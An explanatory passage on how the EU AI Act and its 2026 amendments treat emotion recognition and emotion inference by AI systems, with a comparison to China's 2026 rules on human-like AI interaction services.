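The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore cannot use a camera to check whether call-centre staff are cheerful. Emotion recognition is legal in many other settings, but the Act always classes it as high-risk, according to the law firm William Fry. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use it have had to inform the people exposed to it. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes an exception for systems the law permits for detecting, preventing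 or investigating crime.

The European Union's 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July. They delayed the other duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but not the duty to inform people. They left the bans on manipulation and emotion inference unchanged, and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

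The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A shop therefore has to tell customers if its cameras classify their moods. This duty does not apply to a chatbot that infers from a customer's messages that she is desperate, although her words may reveal more than her face would.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft by the country's internet regulator would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if a user showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. Companies cannot do this without modelling their users, so some ways of protecting people require a system to infer more about them.
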